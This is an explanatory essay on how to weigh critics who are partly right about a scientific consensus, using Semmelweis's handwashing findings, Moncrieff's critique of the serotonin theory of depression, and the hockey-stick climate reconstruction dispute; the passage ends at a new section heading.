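# How to weigh a critic who is partly right about a scientific consensus

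## What it means for a dissenter to be partly right

Ignaz Semmelweis (1818–1865) was a Hungarian physician who showed in Vienna in 1847 that doctors could prevent most deaths from childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, by washing their hands in a chlorine solution. He later claimed that every case had the same cause, which was false as physicians then defined the disease. Other critics have also found a real flaw in what most specialists believe and then defended something that most specialists reject. They appear in medicine, physics and climate science, and lately in arguments over how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. A reader assessing such a critic can judge each claim separately or judge the whole case together with the person who makes it, and the two methods can lead to different verdicts.

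### Semmelweis in Vienna

From 1840, the General Hospital in Vienna trained medical students and junior doctors in its first maternity clinic and midwives in its second. Only the students and doctors also dissected corpses. Loudon (2013) points out in *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth* that the hospital assigned women to the clinics on alternate days, with no clinical selection. The comparison was therefore fairly close to an experiment.

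In March 1847 the pathologist Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed much the same damage as those of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis inferred that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the morgue to the ward, and in mid-May he had the staff of the first clinic start washing their hands in chlorine. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, corrected the discrepancies in Semmelweis's tables and recalculated the first clinic's death rates.

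| Period | Deaths among women admitted | Rate | Practice in the first clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | 2,117 of 18,793 | 11.3% | Autopsies, no washing |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% | Few autopsies, no washing |
| April 1847 | 57 of 312 | 18.3% | Autopsies resume, no washing |
| May 1847 | 36 of 294 | 12.2% | Washing begins in mid-month |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% | Chlorine washing |

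The 4.9% seems to count against Semmelweis, because the death rate more than halved before anyone washed their hands. He attributed the drop to a change of staff. Another assistant physician, Breit, ran the ward during those months, and he and his students rarely went to the morgue. Semmelweis, who dissected regularly, came back on 20 March, and the rate jumped in April. In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing, both clinics lost 1.3% of their patients.

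In the autumn of 1847, staff examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus and then examined others, who fell ill and died. Semmelweis concluded that decaying matter from living patients could also transmit the disease. In a lecture in May 1850 he blamed decaying matter for every case, and he repeated this in his 1861 book. In Sinclair's translation, in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909), absorbed decomposing animal matter produces the blood poisoning "without the exception of a single case".

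The historian Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, calls that claim "certainly false" given how physicians then identified the disease. They went by symptoms and organ damage, and many different things can produce the same symptoms. Semmelweis could make the claim true only by redefining childbed fever as the illness caused by decaying matter, which he did in his book.

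In Carter's reading of the contemporary reviews, nearly all the reviewers agreed with Semmelweis that decaying matter caused some cases of childbed fever and that washing helped with those. They rejected only his claim that it caused every case, though the story is often told as if they rejected handwashing too. But Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant in the first clinic, listed thirty possible causes of the disease in 1855, including chilling, mistakes in diet and emotional disturbance. A doctor who regards dirty hands as one cause among thirty has little reason to make sure that every student washes between every examination. In 1864, when Braun was running the clinic, it acquired an expensive new ventilation system because he believed the disease spread mainly through the air.

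According to Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, the first clinic kept up handwashing only half-heartedly after Semmelweis left, and its death rate peaked at 9.1% in 1854. It is hard to say how many of those deaths were due to lax handwashing, because the evidence for neglect includes Semmelweis's own suspicions of Braun, and his tables show that the death rate at the midwives' clinic also rose that year, to 6.2%. About 130 fewer women would have died at the first clinic in 1854 if it had matched the midwives' rate, and about 340 fewer if it had kept to its own 1848 rate.

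### Two ways of judging

A partly correct dissenter rejects a scientific consensus, is right about at least one flaw in it, and defends a further claim that is disputed or false. Semmelweis is an example. The dominant model is the explanation that most specialists in a field accept at the time. In Vienna, it was that bad air and atmospheric influences, along with many lesser causes, brought on childbed fever. The critique is the dissenter's objection to the dominant model or to the arguments for it. Semmelweis objected that two clinics exposed to the same atmosphere should not have such different rates of the disease. The alternative is the explanation the dissenter offers in place of the dominant model. Semmelweis's alternative was that decaying matter caused every case.

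Claim-by-claim assessment means judging each claim on the evidence for it, whoever makes it. This matters because true findings often come from people whom nobody would choose as a guide. Stang and colleagues list reasons why Semmelweis failed to persuade the leading obstetricians of his day, including that he put off publishing for thirteen years, wrote at repetitive length and insulted his opponents. None of these affects whether washing with chlorine works, and a reader who discounted his claims because of them would have rejected the washing results too. Semmelweis made the same mistake himself. Braun's 1855 survey suggested, as one of thirty causes, that germs of microscopic parasites were getting into maternity patients' wounds. Semmelweis dismissed that whole part of Braun's account as a "chaos" not worth exploring, and so passed over the idea in it that came closest to the truth.

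Holistic assessment means judging the case as a whole, including what it leaves out, how its claims fit together and how reliable its author is. The best argument for it is that a case can mislead even when each separate statement in it passes checking. Semmelweis's treatment of overcrowding is an example. Several obstetricians blamed crowded wards for the disease, and he answered them with a table of monthly figures in which less crowded months were no safer. However, when deaths mounted in the first clinic, the hospital moved many sick women to other wards, and the clinic did not count those who died there. Stang and colleagues also find no sign in the figures for those years that crowding mattered. But they find that deaths did rise with crowding in the first clinic after the transfers stopped, and in the second clinic, which never moved patients on that scale. They conclude that Semmelweis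 seems to have been mistaken. He had described the transfers himself a few pages before the table, where they strengthened his case because they meant that the true gap between the clinics was even larger than the recorded one. A reader could find the problem by comparing the two passages, but not by checking the table line by line.

### Four questions in one dispute

People often confuse several questions when they argue about a dissenter. The narrowest is whether a particular claim is true. A well-informed doctor in 1861 could have accepted Semmelweis's claim that handwashing prevented childbed fever and rejected his claim that every case had the same cause, without having any opinion of Semmelweis himself.

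How far to trust unchecked claims depends on the person making them. Semmelweis also asserted that epidemic influences had never caused any case of childbed fever, and that every epidemic in the medical literature had been preventable. Readers could not verify this for outbreaks in distant cities decades earlier, so those who believed it did so partly because he had been right about handwashing. How much one success should count toward trusting a person's unchecked claims depends on source reliability, which is how strongly the person's assertions depend on whether they are true.

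A dissenter's alternative can also deserve research even if it is false as stated. In 1862 Carl Mayrhofer became second assistant to Braun, who encouraged him to look for the cause of childbed fever and obtained a better microscope for him. Mayrhofer found micro-organisms in the uterine discharges of more than a hundred living and dead victims. He grew the organisms in a sugar solution, filtered them out and injected them into rabbits, which sickened and died. He had started from Braun's view that germs travel through the air, but by 1865 he held that the examining finger was the usual carrier and that one cause explained all cases, a view much closer to Semmelweis's. Carter thinks it very likely that Semmelweis had influenced him, though the evidence is largely circumstantial, since Mayrhofer never mentioned him. If Carter is right, the idea of a single cause helped to organise a productive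 search even though Semmelweis had named the wrong one.

Whether to act on a dissenter's theory before the question is settled depends on what people could lose by it, as well as on how likely it is to be right. Suppose that a doctor in Vienna in 1848 gave handwashing only one chance in ten of cutting the maternal death rate from 11% to 2%. Washing would still save about nine women in every thousand on average. It would take only some chlorine and a few minutes, and the women would lose nothing if the theory was wrong. Acting on a dissenter's theory is far more dangerous when patients could lose a treatment that works. Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential*, an opinion piece, recalls that the South African health minister Manto Tshabalala-Msimang promoted beetroot, lemon juice and garlic as a treatment for HIV, under a government that doubted the established science of AIDS.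 Experts later attributed more than 300,000 deaths to that government's policies.

### Why a consensus counts as evidence

Most people cannot check the science in any of these disputes, and what they usually have to go on is what specialists think. A scientific consensus is a broad agreement among the people who have studied a question and are competent to test the answer. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose account Cormick and Edelsztein, in *Scratching where it doesn’t itch*, set out and criticise, calls a consensus robust when "the vast majority of diverse inquirers" converge on a conclusion. She advises laypeople to accept it at that point, even if a handful of scientists still dissent, and to suspend judgment before then. (She also proposes tests for telling which experts deserve trust, as Alvin Goldman did before her.)

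This advice makes sense because specialists have the means to find an error, and a scientist who overturns an accepted result can make a career of it. Even if specialists are not especially wise or honest, some of them would probably have noticed if the result were wrong and persuaded others. Agreement is therefore more probable when a claim is true than when it is false, so it is evidence for the claim. This evidence is stronger when the specialists reached their views more independently. A hundred doctors who learned the same doctrine from the same textbook add little to the textbook, which is why the word "diverse" matters in Anderson's definition.

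The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objects that ranking people by scientific standing gives power to whichever group has captured the ranking. Cormick and Edelsztein reply that such a group could silence criticism only by capturing a discipline everywhere at once, because otherwise specialists elsewhere could still object. The history of childbed fever fits their reply fairly well. Obstetricians in Vienna and Prague mostly agreed with one another, but Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen (1795) and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston (1843) had suspected that birth attendants transmitted the disease, and many British physicians already accepted contagion. A layperson who looked beyond the German-speaking clinics would have found no robust consensus and, following Anderson's rule, would have suspended judgment, which seems about right given what Semmelweis had published by 1850.

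Cormick and Edelsztein also distinguish two ways of resisting a consensus. Some people who deny man-made global warming claim that climate scientists do not really agree. Flat-earthers grant that scientists agree but attribute it to a massive deception. A partly correct dissenter usually claims, more modestly, that the specialists do agree but have overlooked something on one particular point. We can then treat the consensus as a starting probability and ask how far the dissenter's evidence should move it.

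### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for how much evidence should change a belief. The prior is the probability one gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. One also needs the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, because evidence that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's mind.

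Take a doctor in early 1848 who trusts his colleagues and gives a prior of 10% to the claim that handwashing prevents most childbed fever. He then reads that during seven months of washing the first clinic lost 3.04% of its patients, the result that the Viennese physician Ferdinand Hebra had reported on Semmelweis's behalf. Suppose he thinks a rate that low has a probability of 80% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. (These percentages, unlike the death rate, are invented for the example.) Then

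posterior = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%.

The doctor began as a sceptic, but the evidence was quite good, and he now thinks the claim about as likely as not. Professor Levy of Copenhagen, one of the first to respond, attributed the result to chance, and Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, agreed. They were disputing the 10% probability that a clinic would have such a good run without washing. If that probability were 40%, the same evidence would raise the doctor's confidence in the claim from 10% to only 18%.

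Semmelweis's monthly tables give Levy some support. From March to September 1841, with no washing, the first clinic recorded 51 deaths among 1,612 women, or 3.2%. But Semmelweis estimated that the clinic moved 60 to 80 of its 255 patients to other wards in May 1841 alone, so the real rate in those months was probably much higher. Klein compared the 3.04% with 5.6% for the first five months of 1847, but Lynøe and colleagues argue that the 5.6% came from an error in the number of births for February, which was recorded as 912 but was probably 312. With 312 births, the rate for those five months is 7.8%.

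Better evidence existed by the end of 1848, when a full year of handwashing had brought the death rate down to 1.27%. If that result had an 80% chance of occurring if the claim was true and a 5% chance if it was false, a doctor who was still only 18% confident in the claim after reading Levy would have moved to about 78%. But Semmelweis did not publish the 1848 figures until 1861.

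## How to divide a dissenter's case into separate claims

Bayes' rule works on one claim at a time, and the doctor in the example only had to decide whether handwashing prevents most childbed fever. But dissenters usually make many claims. The evidence for one may have no bearing on the others, so a reader needs to list the claims before weighing any of them.

### The six kinds of claim

A dissenter's claims are mostly of six kinds. The first is an observation, which is something that somebody measured or counted, such as the death rates in the two Vienna clinics. The second is that the experts made an error, either a step in their argument that does not follow or a fact that they got wrong. The third is the consequence, which is what the experts would have to give up if they corrected the error. They have to give it up only if the error is material, meaning that correcting it changes the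 conclusion. The fourth is an alternative to the experts' conclusion, and the fifth is a practical recommendation. The sixth, which most dissenters include, is an account of why the experts went wrong, which may involve money, vanity or training.

The different kinds of claim in a dissenter's case need different evidence. A reader can check an observation against the data, and an alleged error by following the argument. Judging a recommendation takes figures for its benefits and harms, and some view of how much each matters. An explanation of why the experts went wrong, such as bad motives, cannot show that they did go wrong, because people with bad motives are often right.

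Once the claims are listed, the next step is to ask, for each one, which others would lose their support if it were false. The resulting list of dependencies often shows that the dissenter's best-known claim supports much less of the case than it seems to. The step after that is to find out who actually held the view under attack, and in what words. Otherwise the critic may get credit for refuting something no specialist believed, or the specialists may get away with disowning something they told the public for years.

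### Moncrieff's case against the serotonin theory

Serotonin is a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The British psychiatrist Alec Coppen seems to have been the first to propose, in 1967, that too little of it might cause depression (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, *Fifty years on*, 2023). The idea reached the public in the 1990s along with a new class of antidepressants, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs). These drugs block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gap between nerve cells.

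Joanna Moncrieff, a psychiatrist at University College London, rejects the theory and much of the case for the drugs. Her main claims fit the six kinds fairly well.

| Kind | Moncrieff's claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Research has found no consistent evidence that depressed people have low serotonin | The studies of serotonin |
| Error | People infer a chemical fault in depression from the fact that the drugs seem to help | Logic, and somebody having argued this way |
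| Consequence | The drugs probably do not act on a mechanism underlying depression | The observation, and the assumption that a mechanism nobody has demonstrated is unlikely |
| Alternative | The drugs blunt emotions or strengthen the placebo effect | Studies of what the drugs do |
| Recommendation | Patients should know all this, and might then decide against the drugs | The size of the benefit, the harms, and what doctors have told patients |
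| Why the experts went wrong | Professional and commercial interests shape what counts as knowledge | There being an error to explain |

The observation made the headlines, but the alternative does not depend on it at all, and the recommendation depends on it only in part.

### Who held the theory

Many psychiatrists responded that Moncrieff had attacked a theory nobody held. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a review paper on the ‘serotonin theory of depression’*, Michael Bloomfield of University College London said he did not think he had met any serious psychiatrist who blamed all depression on a simple serotonin imbalance. Senior psychiatrists writing in Psychiatric Times compared her attack to refuting the medieval theory of black bile (*Serotonin or Not, Antidepressants Work*, 2022).

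*The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which 80% or more of people believed that science had established a "chemical imbalance" as the cause of depression. It also cites standard textbooks that gave the serotonin theory qualified support. *Serotonin and Depression* (2005) had already described a gap between the claims in drug advertisements and what the scientific literature supported. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, one of Moncrieff's sharpest critics, concedes that patient leaflets commonly used the phrase "chemical imbalance" until recently. The broader theory still appears in journals. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* (2026) describes impaired signalling by serotonin and two related chemicals as the cause of depressive symptoms, in what it calls the theory's "widely accepted contemporary form".

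Part of the trouble is that "the serotonin theory" covers several theories. In *Dummies Guide to “The British Professor Leading the Controversial Backlash Against Antidepressants”* (2025), Aftab separates four:

- Low serotonin causes depression.
- Some or all depressed patients have altered serotonin signalling, for instance in the sensitivity of certain receptors.
- Serotonin connects depressive symptoms to a fault elsewhere in the brain.
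- The serotonin system works normally in depression, but it helps to regulate mood, so a drug can improve mood by acting on it.

Patients mostly heard that low serotonin causes depression, or a vaguer claim that sounded similar. Researchers who still defend a role for serotonin generally mean another version of the claim. "Nobody believed it" is therefore a fair reply on behalf of most specialists, but a poor defence of what doctors and drug companies told patients.

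### What the studies of serotonin show

Moncrieff and her colleagues carried out an umbrella review, a review of existing reviews. They searched the literature up to December 2020 and included 17 studies from six areas of research. They did not pool the results into a single figure, because many of the reviews covered the same underlying studies.

The genetic evidence was the strongest. Small early studies had linked a short version of the serotonin transporter gene to depression, especially in people who had been through stressful events. The two largest and best studies, with 115,257 and 43,165 people, found no link with depression, with or without stress. Two meta-analyses also found no difference between depressed and healthy people in spinal-fluid levels of serotonin's breakdown product. Brain scans did show that depressed people had fewer transporters in some regions. Moncrieff and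 colleagues argue that this would point to more serotonin between the cells, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because most of the patients had taken antidepressants.

Researchers have also tried to lower serotonin directly. Volunteers took a drink that lacks tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, and reported their mood hours later. Most healthy volunteers felt no different. A group of 75 with a family history of depression showed a weak effect.

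Phil Cowen, an Oxford pharmacologist who had studied serotonin in depression for three decades, told the Science Media Centre that he broadly agreed with the review's conclusions but lacked its authors' "adamantine certainty". A year later he was one of 35 people who signed a critical comment, *A leaky umbrella has little value* (Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues, 2023). They object to how the review selected and graded studies and to how it interpreted the brain scans. For example, they point out that fewer transporters could also mean fewer serotonin neurons.

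Their best evidence comes from tryptophan depletion in people who had recovered from depression and were no longer on medication. In a 2007 meta-analysis, depletion lowered these people's mood by 1.9 standard deviations, or about 1.1 without one possible outlier, and both are large effects. Moncrieff and colleagues list this result in their review's main table, though Jauhar and colleagues accuse the review of omitting it. However, the review's text mentions only a "slightly greater mood reduction" in people diagnosed with depression, which understates the effect.

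In *Contradictory responses to our review of serotonin and depression*, Moncrieff (2023) replies that these older studies involved at most 180 patients, that most of them were taking or had taken antidepressants, and that later studies contradict the finding. She adds that depletion does not make healthy people depressed, which she calls the real test. It is a good test of whether low serotonin is enough by itself to cause depression. But low serotonin could still tip a vulnerable person into depression, and studying healthy volunteers cannot tell us much about that. Studying recovered patients could, but the effects of their past treatment are hard to separate from their vulnerability. Only a larger study of people who had never taken antidepressants is likely to settle the question.

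### From weak evidence to no abnormality

The claim that "there is no consistent evidence of low serotonin" is easily confused with the stronger claim that "no serotonin abnormality exists". In *Anatomy of Moncrieff's Anti-Medication Playbook*, Aftab accuses Moncrieff of acting as if she had shown the stronger claim. She is more careful in her written reply to the critics, where she concludes only that no reasonable scientist could call the link established. But she also argues there that antidepressants are unlikely to work by targeting underlying mechanisms "since these have not been demonstrated", which treats undemonstrated mechanisms as improbable.

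Failing to find something is stronger evidence against its existence when the search was likely to find it. If one depressed patient in ten had a spinal-fluid level one standard deviation below normal and the rest were normal, the average for all patients would be only a tenth of a standard deviation low. One of the two meta-analyses of spinal fluid, with 435 patients and 380 controls, has a 95% interval of −0.26 to 0.17 standard deviations, so it could not rule out a difference that small. The same results are much harder to reconcile with a large deficit in most patients. The umbrella review is therefore strong evidence against the theory patients heard, but only weak evidence against an abnormality in a minority of patients.

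Most of the measurements were also indirect. Researchers have only recently been able to estimate serotonin release in the living brain. They inject a radioactive tracer that attaches to serotonin receptors and scan the brain by positron emission tomography (PET). Then they give amphetamine, which makes nerve cells release serotonin, and scan again to see how much of the tracer the serotonin has displaced. The first such study in depression found less serotonin release in 17 patients who were not taking antidepressants than in healthy controls. It appeared after the umbrella review, and Jauhar and colleagues cite it as a reason not to abandon the research.

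Aftab has good reason to welcome the finding, but he calls it weak and preliminary and notes that the difference between the groups was not striking. The finding should make a reader only slightly more confident that some patients have a serotonin abnormality. Even so, it makes the claim that no abnormality exists harder to defend than the claim that nobody has established one.

### Whether the drugs work

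We can't tell from any of this whether antidepressants help people. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) is the largest source on that question. It is a network meta-analysis, which combines trials that compare drugs with placebo and trials that compare them with one another, and it covers 522 double-blind trials with 116,477 participants. All 21 drugs did better than placebo, with an average advantage of 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34). If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on a drug did better than about 62% of patients on placebo.

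Cipriani and colleagues describe most of the effects as modest. They rated only 18% of the trials at low risk of bias, and drug companies had funded 78%. Smaller and older trials tended to show larger benefits, which may be a sign of bias. A sceptic could reasonably think the true advantage is below 0.30. But the calculation does not depend on depressed people lacking serotonin, so refuting the serotonin theory does not change the figure.

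A treatment can work even though the theory behind it is false, as chlorine washing did in Vienna. Aftab gives the example of diuretics, which relieve heart failure by acting on healthy kidneys. In depression, the drugs came before the theory. Researchers noticed in the 1950s that reserpine, which depletes serotonin and related chemicals, seemed to make some patients depressed, and that other drugs relieved depression. They proposed the chemical theory to explain these effects, so the theory's failure does not invalidate those observations.

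Moncrieff makes half of this argument herself. She and her colleagues correctly object to inferring a chemical fault from the fact that the drugs seem to help. If a drug can help without correcting a fault, then the absence of a fault is no evidence that the drug does not help, and little evidence about how it helps.

She proposes a "drug-centred" account, in which antidepressants alter the mind in a general way rather than correcting a disease. On this account, they lower scores on depression scales by numbing emotions somewhat. She also suggests that patients may realise from side effects that they are on the real drug, which would strengthen the placebo effect. In the trials, every drug except agomelatine led to clearly more dropouts from side effects than placebo did, so some patients may well have guessed which treatment they were getting. These figures don't show how large any resulting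 bias would be.

The idea that antidepressants help by blunting emotions can be tested, and Aftab says the studies that have tested it have not supported it. Moncrieff argues that others must rule it out before they can claim the drugs act on a biological mechanism of depression. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who claims to know the mechanism. But it does not make blunting the default explanation, and the umbrella review did not test whether blunting explains the benefit.

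### Withdrawal and the decision to take the drugs

Moncrieff's strongest practical point is about stopping antidepressants. As Moncrieff and co-authors recall in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* (2025), doctors used to regard withdrawal symptoms as mild and brief. Then a 2019 review by Davies and Read estimated that 56% of people who stop have symptoms and that nearly half of those people call them severe, and some guidelines changed. In a 2024 meta-analysis by Henssler and colleagues, which covered 62 groups of patients, 31% had at least one symptom after stopping an antidepressant. Henssler's team then subtracted the rate among people who stopped taking a placebo, because nausea and poor sleep are common anyway and people who expect symptoms tend to notice them.

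Moncrieff and co-authors reanalysed these data in 2025 and calculated a different incidence. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler reply in *Double counting, double standards* (2025) that the reanalysis dropped 97% of the patients and ignored the placebo results. If so, it is a weak basis for estimating how much of the incidence the drugs themselves cause, although the placebo results do not show how severe the symptoms were for patients stopping a drug.

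Much of the disagreement comes from differences in study method. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* reports symptoms in about 55% of people in surveys and open studies and 30% in double-blind ones. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* (2025), half of the patients who stopped had four or more symptoms, against 21% of a control group. The 29-point difference estimates the effect of stopping the drug, but its interval runs from 8% to 72%. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a clinical guideline, states that up to half of long-term users may have symptoms. It describes these as generally mild to moderate and gone within a few weeks, but notes reports of severe symptoms that lasted for months. Rennwald and Hengartner (2025), in *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*,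 found only seven studies of symptoms lasting six weeks or longer, so nobody can say with confidence how common such symptoms are.

This matters more because people take the drugs for so long. About half of British users have taken them for more than a year, and nearly half of American users for more than five years, but the trials in the 2018 meta-analysis typically lasted eight weeks. In separate trials of longer use, continuing a drug cut the relapse rate from about 40% to 20% among patients who had responded to it. But these trials often take people off the drug abruptly, and low mood is a withdrawal symptom, so some of the apparent relapses may be withdrawal.

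Withdrawal would be just as serious if the serotonin theory were true, so readers should take it into account even if they think Moncrieff is wrong about serotonin. Nor would her being right about serotonin establish how often withdrawal happens. The theory does matter to the recommendation in another way, because someone whose doctor told them that they lacked serotonin may have started or kept taking a drug for a false reason. Moncrieff is right that such patients deserve to know, and that some might have chosen differently. The claim that the drugs have no use is much larger. According to Aftab, she told the *Sunday Times* that she was "not convinced" they had any, but to support that position she would need to explain away the trial results.

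Moncrieff's last claim is about why the experts went wrong. In *Wishful thinking dressed up in scientific terminology*, Moncrieff (2025) argues that psychiatrists try to control the message that reaches the public, in line with professional and commercial interests. Commercial interests did help to spread the chemical-imbalance story, and Aftab agrees that advertisers exploited it. He also blames campaigners who hoped that a biological explanation would reduce stigma, and the difficulty of explaining a complicated condition simply. But we can't tell which results are wrong from the fact that drug companies funded research. Cipriani and colleagues found no substantial difference in response between trials with and without industry funding, though they had few trials without it to compare.

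### Two ways the division goes wrong

A reader who divides a case too finely may separate claims that should be accepted or rejected together. Moncrieff and colleagues suggest that depressed patients have fewer serotonin transporters because past antidepressant use changed their brains. Such changes, if lasting, would also help explain why some people have withdrawal symptoms for months. Since the first claim is about serotonin and the second is about harm, a reader could easily accept one and dismiss the other without noticing that both assume antidepressants cause lasting changes in the brain.

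Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the drugs cause such lasting changes, and both claims depend entirely on this. Treating the claims as independent would give a 25% chance that both are right, when the true figure is 50%. Evidence against one would also count against the other. Jauhar and colleagues point out that 149 of the 364 patients in one of the transporter meta-analyses had never taken antidepressants. If those patients also had fewer transporters, the drugs could not fully explain the reduction, and there would be less reason to believe that they cause lasting changes.

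The opposite mistake is to accept an unproved claim because it is worded like a well-supported one. "Antidepressants do not correct a serotonin deficiency" and "antidepressants do not work" can sound like the same finding, especially to someone who has always heard that antidepressants work by correcting a deficiency. Aftab describes a similar switch involving lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. By his account, Moncrieff and colleagues found the trials inconclusive on whether lithium prevents suicide, and Moncrieff then told the public that it does not.

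Moncrieff's critics also combine separate claims. Jauhar and colleagues say in their title that the evidence "clearly indicates the serotonin system is implicated in depression". "Implicated" could mean anything from a deficiency that causes the illness to a minor part in regulating mood, and they conclude only that the system has some role in vulnerable people and seems "perturbed". They add that the proven efficacy of SSRIs lends credibility to this view, which comes close to inferring a fault in the serotonin system from the drugs' success, an error Moncrieff had pointed out.

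## How to tell whether a real flaw changes the conclusion

Once a reader has separated a critic's claims, it is often fairly easy to confirm that the experts made a mistake, but harder to tell what the mistake changes. Correcting the apparently misrecorded births in Vienna makes the fall in deaths with handwashing larger and makes chance a worse explanation for it. Giving up the serotonin theory does not change how well antidepressants did in trials.

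We can test whether a flaw is material by writing down the exact conclusion, correcting the faulty step and rerunning the analysis to see whether the conclusion changes. The exact wording matters because one flaw can ruin a precise claim and leave a broader one untouched. Rerunning the analysis shows whether the original argument survives, but a true conclusion can have a bad first argument, so we should also look for independent data and methods that reach the same conclusion without using that step.

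### The hockey stick

Widespread thermometer records go back only about 150 years. To estimate earlier temperatures, researchers use proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores that vary with the climate. They work out how the proxies relate to thermometer readings over a calibration period, check that relationship against readings from other years, and then apply it to older proxy data.

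In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes did this for the Northern Hemisphere back to 1400, and in 1999 they extended the curve to the year 1000. The curve fell slowly for centuries and then rose sharply in the twentieth, like a hockey stick. They concluded that the late twentieth century was the warmest period of the millennium, and that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, featured the graph in its 2001 report, and many people took it as proof that humans were warming the planet.

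The best-known critics were Stephen McIntyre, who worked for a mineral exploration company in Toronto, and Ross McKitrick, an economist who co-wrote a climate report for the US Department of Energy in 2025. Their main statistical objection was to how Mann's team had condensed the tree-ring data.

### What the centring did

Seventy North American tree-ring series reached back to 1400, far more than from most other regions. Mann's team condensed them by principal component analysis, which replaces many series with a few weighted combinations of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation in the data as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. Researchers keep only the first few.

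The method measures variation as squared distance from a baseline, which is normally each series' average over the whole period. Mann's team used the average for 1902–1980 instead. Suppose a series is 0 in every year from 1400 to 1901 and 1 in every year from 1902 to 1980. Its squared distances from its overall average of 0.14 add up to about 68. Measured from its 1902–1980 average of 1, they add up to 502, more than seven times as much. A series whose 1902–1980 average matches its overall average is unaffected. This baseline therefore inflates the measured variation of series with a hockey-stick shape, and they dominate the first component.

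McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, demonstrated this with simulated noise. In each of 10,000 runs they generated 70 artificial series with no trend but with the persistence of real tree rings, in which good years tend to follow good years. They counted a component as a hockey stick if its 1902–1980 average lay at least one standard deviation from its overall average. With normal centring, the first component was a hockey stick 15.3% of the time. With Mann's centring, it was one over 99% of the time. (About half of these pointed downwards, but a later step in Mann's method would turn them the right way up.)

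The experiment shows that the method can produce a hockey stick from noise, but not that it did so with the real trees. In the noise, the first component typically accounted for 13% of the variation, and it exceeded 23% in only one run in a hundred. In the real data it accounted for 38%, so the real trees had something in common that the noise lacked, though this could have been anything that affected many trees at once. The simulated noise may also have drifted too much, because McIntyre and McKitrick copied its persistence from the real series, and some of that persistence may have come from the climate.

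### Running the analysis again

Wahl and Ammann (2007), in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, wrote their own version of Mann's method, confirmed that it reproduced the original curve, and then changed the disputed steps. They judged each version by its reduction of error (RE) in 1854–1901, years they had kept out of the calibration:

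RE = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of guessing the 1902–1980 average every year)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than the guess scores 0. The table shows scores for the version of the method that covers the early fifteenth century, the most disputed period. The Gaspé series comes from eastern Canada and is based on few trees in those years. The bristlecone pines grow in the western United States.

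| Version | RE |
|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 0.48 |
| Without Gaspé, original centring | 0.34 |
| Without Gaspé, normal centring | 0.18 |
| All series used individually, no principal components | 0.36 |
| The same, without bristlecones | 0.06 |
| Principal components, normal centring, without Gaspé or bristlecones | −0.20 |

Dropping Gaspé raised early fifteenth-century temperatures by about 0.05 °C on average, and normal centring added about another 0.05 °C. With both changes, the warmest year of the fifteenth century was about 0.6 °C below the highest temperatures of the late twentieth century. The centring mistake was therefore real, but it did not change the conclusion that the late twentieth century was the warmest period in six hundred years.

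Other researchers had found much the same. Huybers (2005), in *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”*, confirmed the bias but showed that a simple average of the North American series hardly changes with the centring. Eduardo Zorita and Hans von Storch, who had criticised Mann's method on other grounds, tried the biased centring on a simulated climate. They found that it caused "only very minor deviations" but advised against using it again, according to a passage quoted in *Reconciling Zorita* (2006), a post on McIntyre's blog, Climate Audit.

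Huybers also thought that McIntyre and McKitrick had exaggerated the bias, because their comparison left out a common step, dividing each series by its standard deviation. On McIntyre and McKitrick's measure of hockey-stick shape, the first component of the real data scored 1.6 with Mann's method, 0.3 with theirs, and 0.8 with normal centring and the division. In *Reply to Huybers #1* (2005), McIntyre answered that the division was unnecessary because the series were already in common units, and that he was not proposing a method of his own.

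Correcting the step also leaves a choice about how many components to keep in the rerun. With normal centring and no division by the standard deviation, the bristlecone pattern drops from the first component to the fourth. Mann's team had kept two components for this period. If we still keep two, the reconstruction for the early fifteenth century fails verification, but if we keep four or five, the result is close to the original. Mann's side argued on the blog RealClimate that their original selection rule, applied to the recentred data, would have kept five. We can therefore hold fixed either the number of components or the rule for choosing it. Holding the rule fixed makes more sense, because the number two suited data that had been centred differently. But McIntyre reasonably replied that the hemisphere's climate history now depended on a fourth component that came mostly from one kind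 of tree.

### Bristlecone pines

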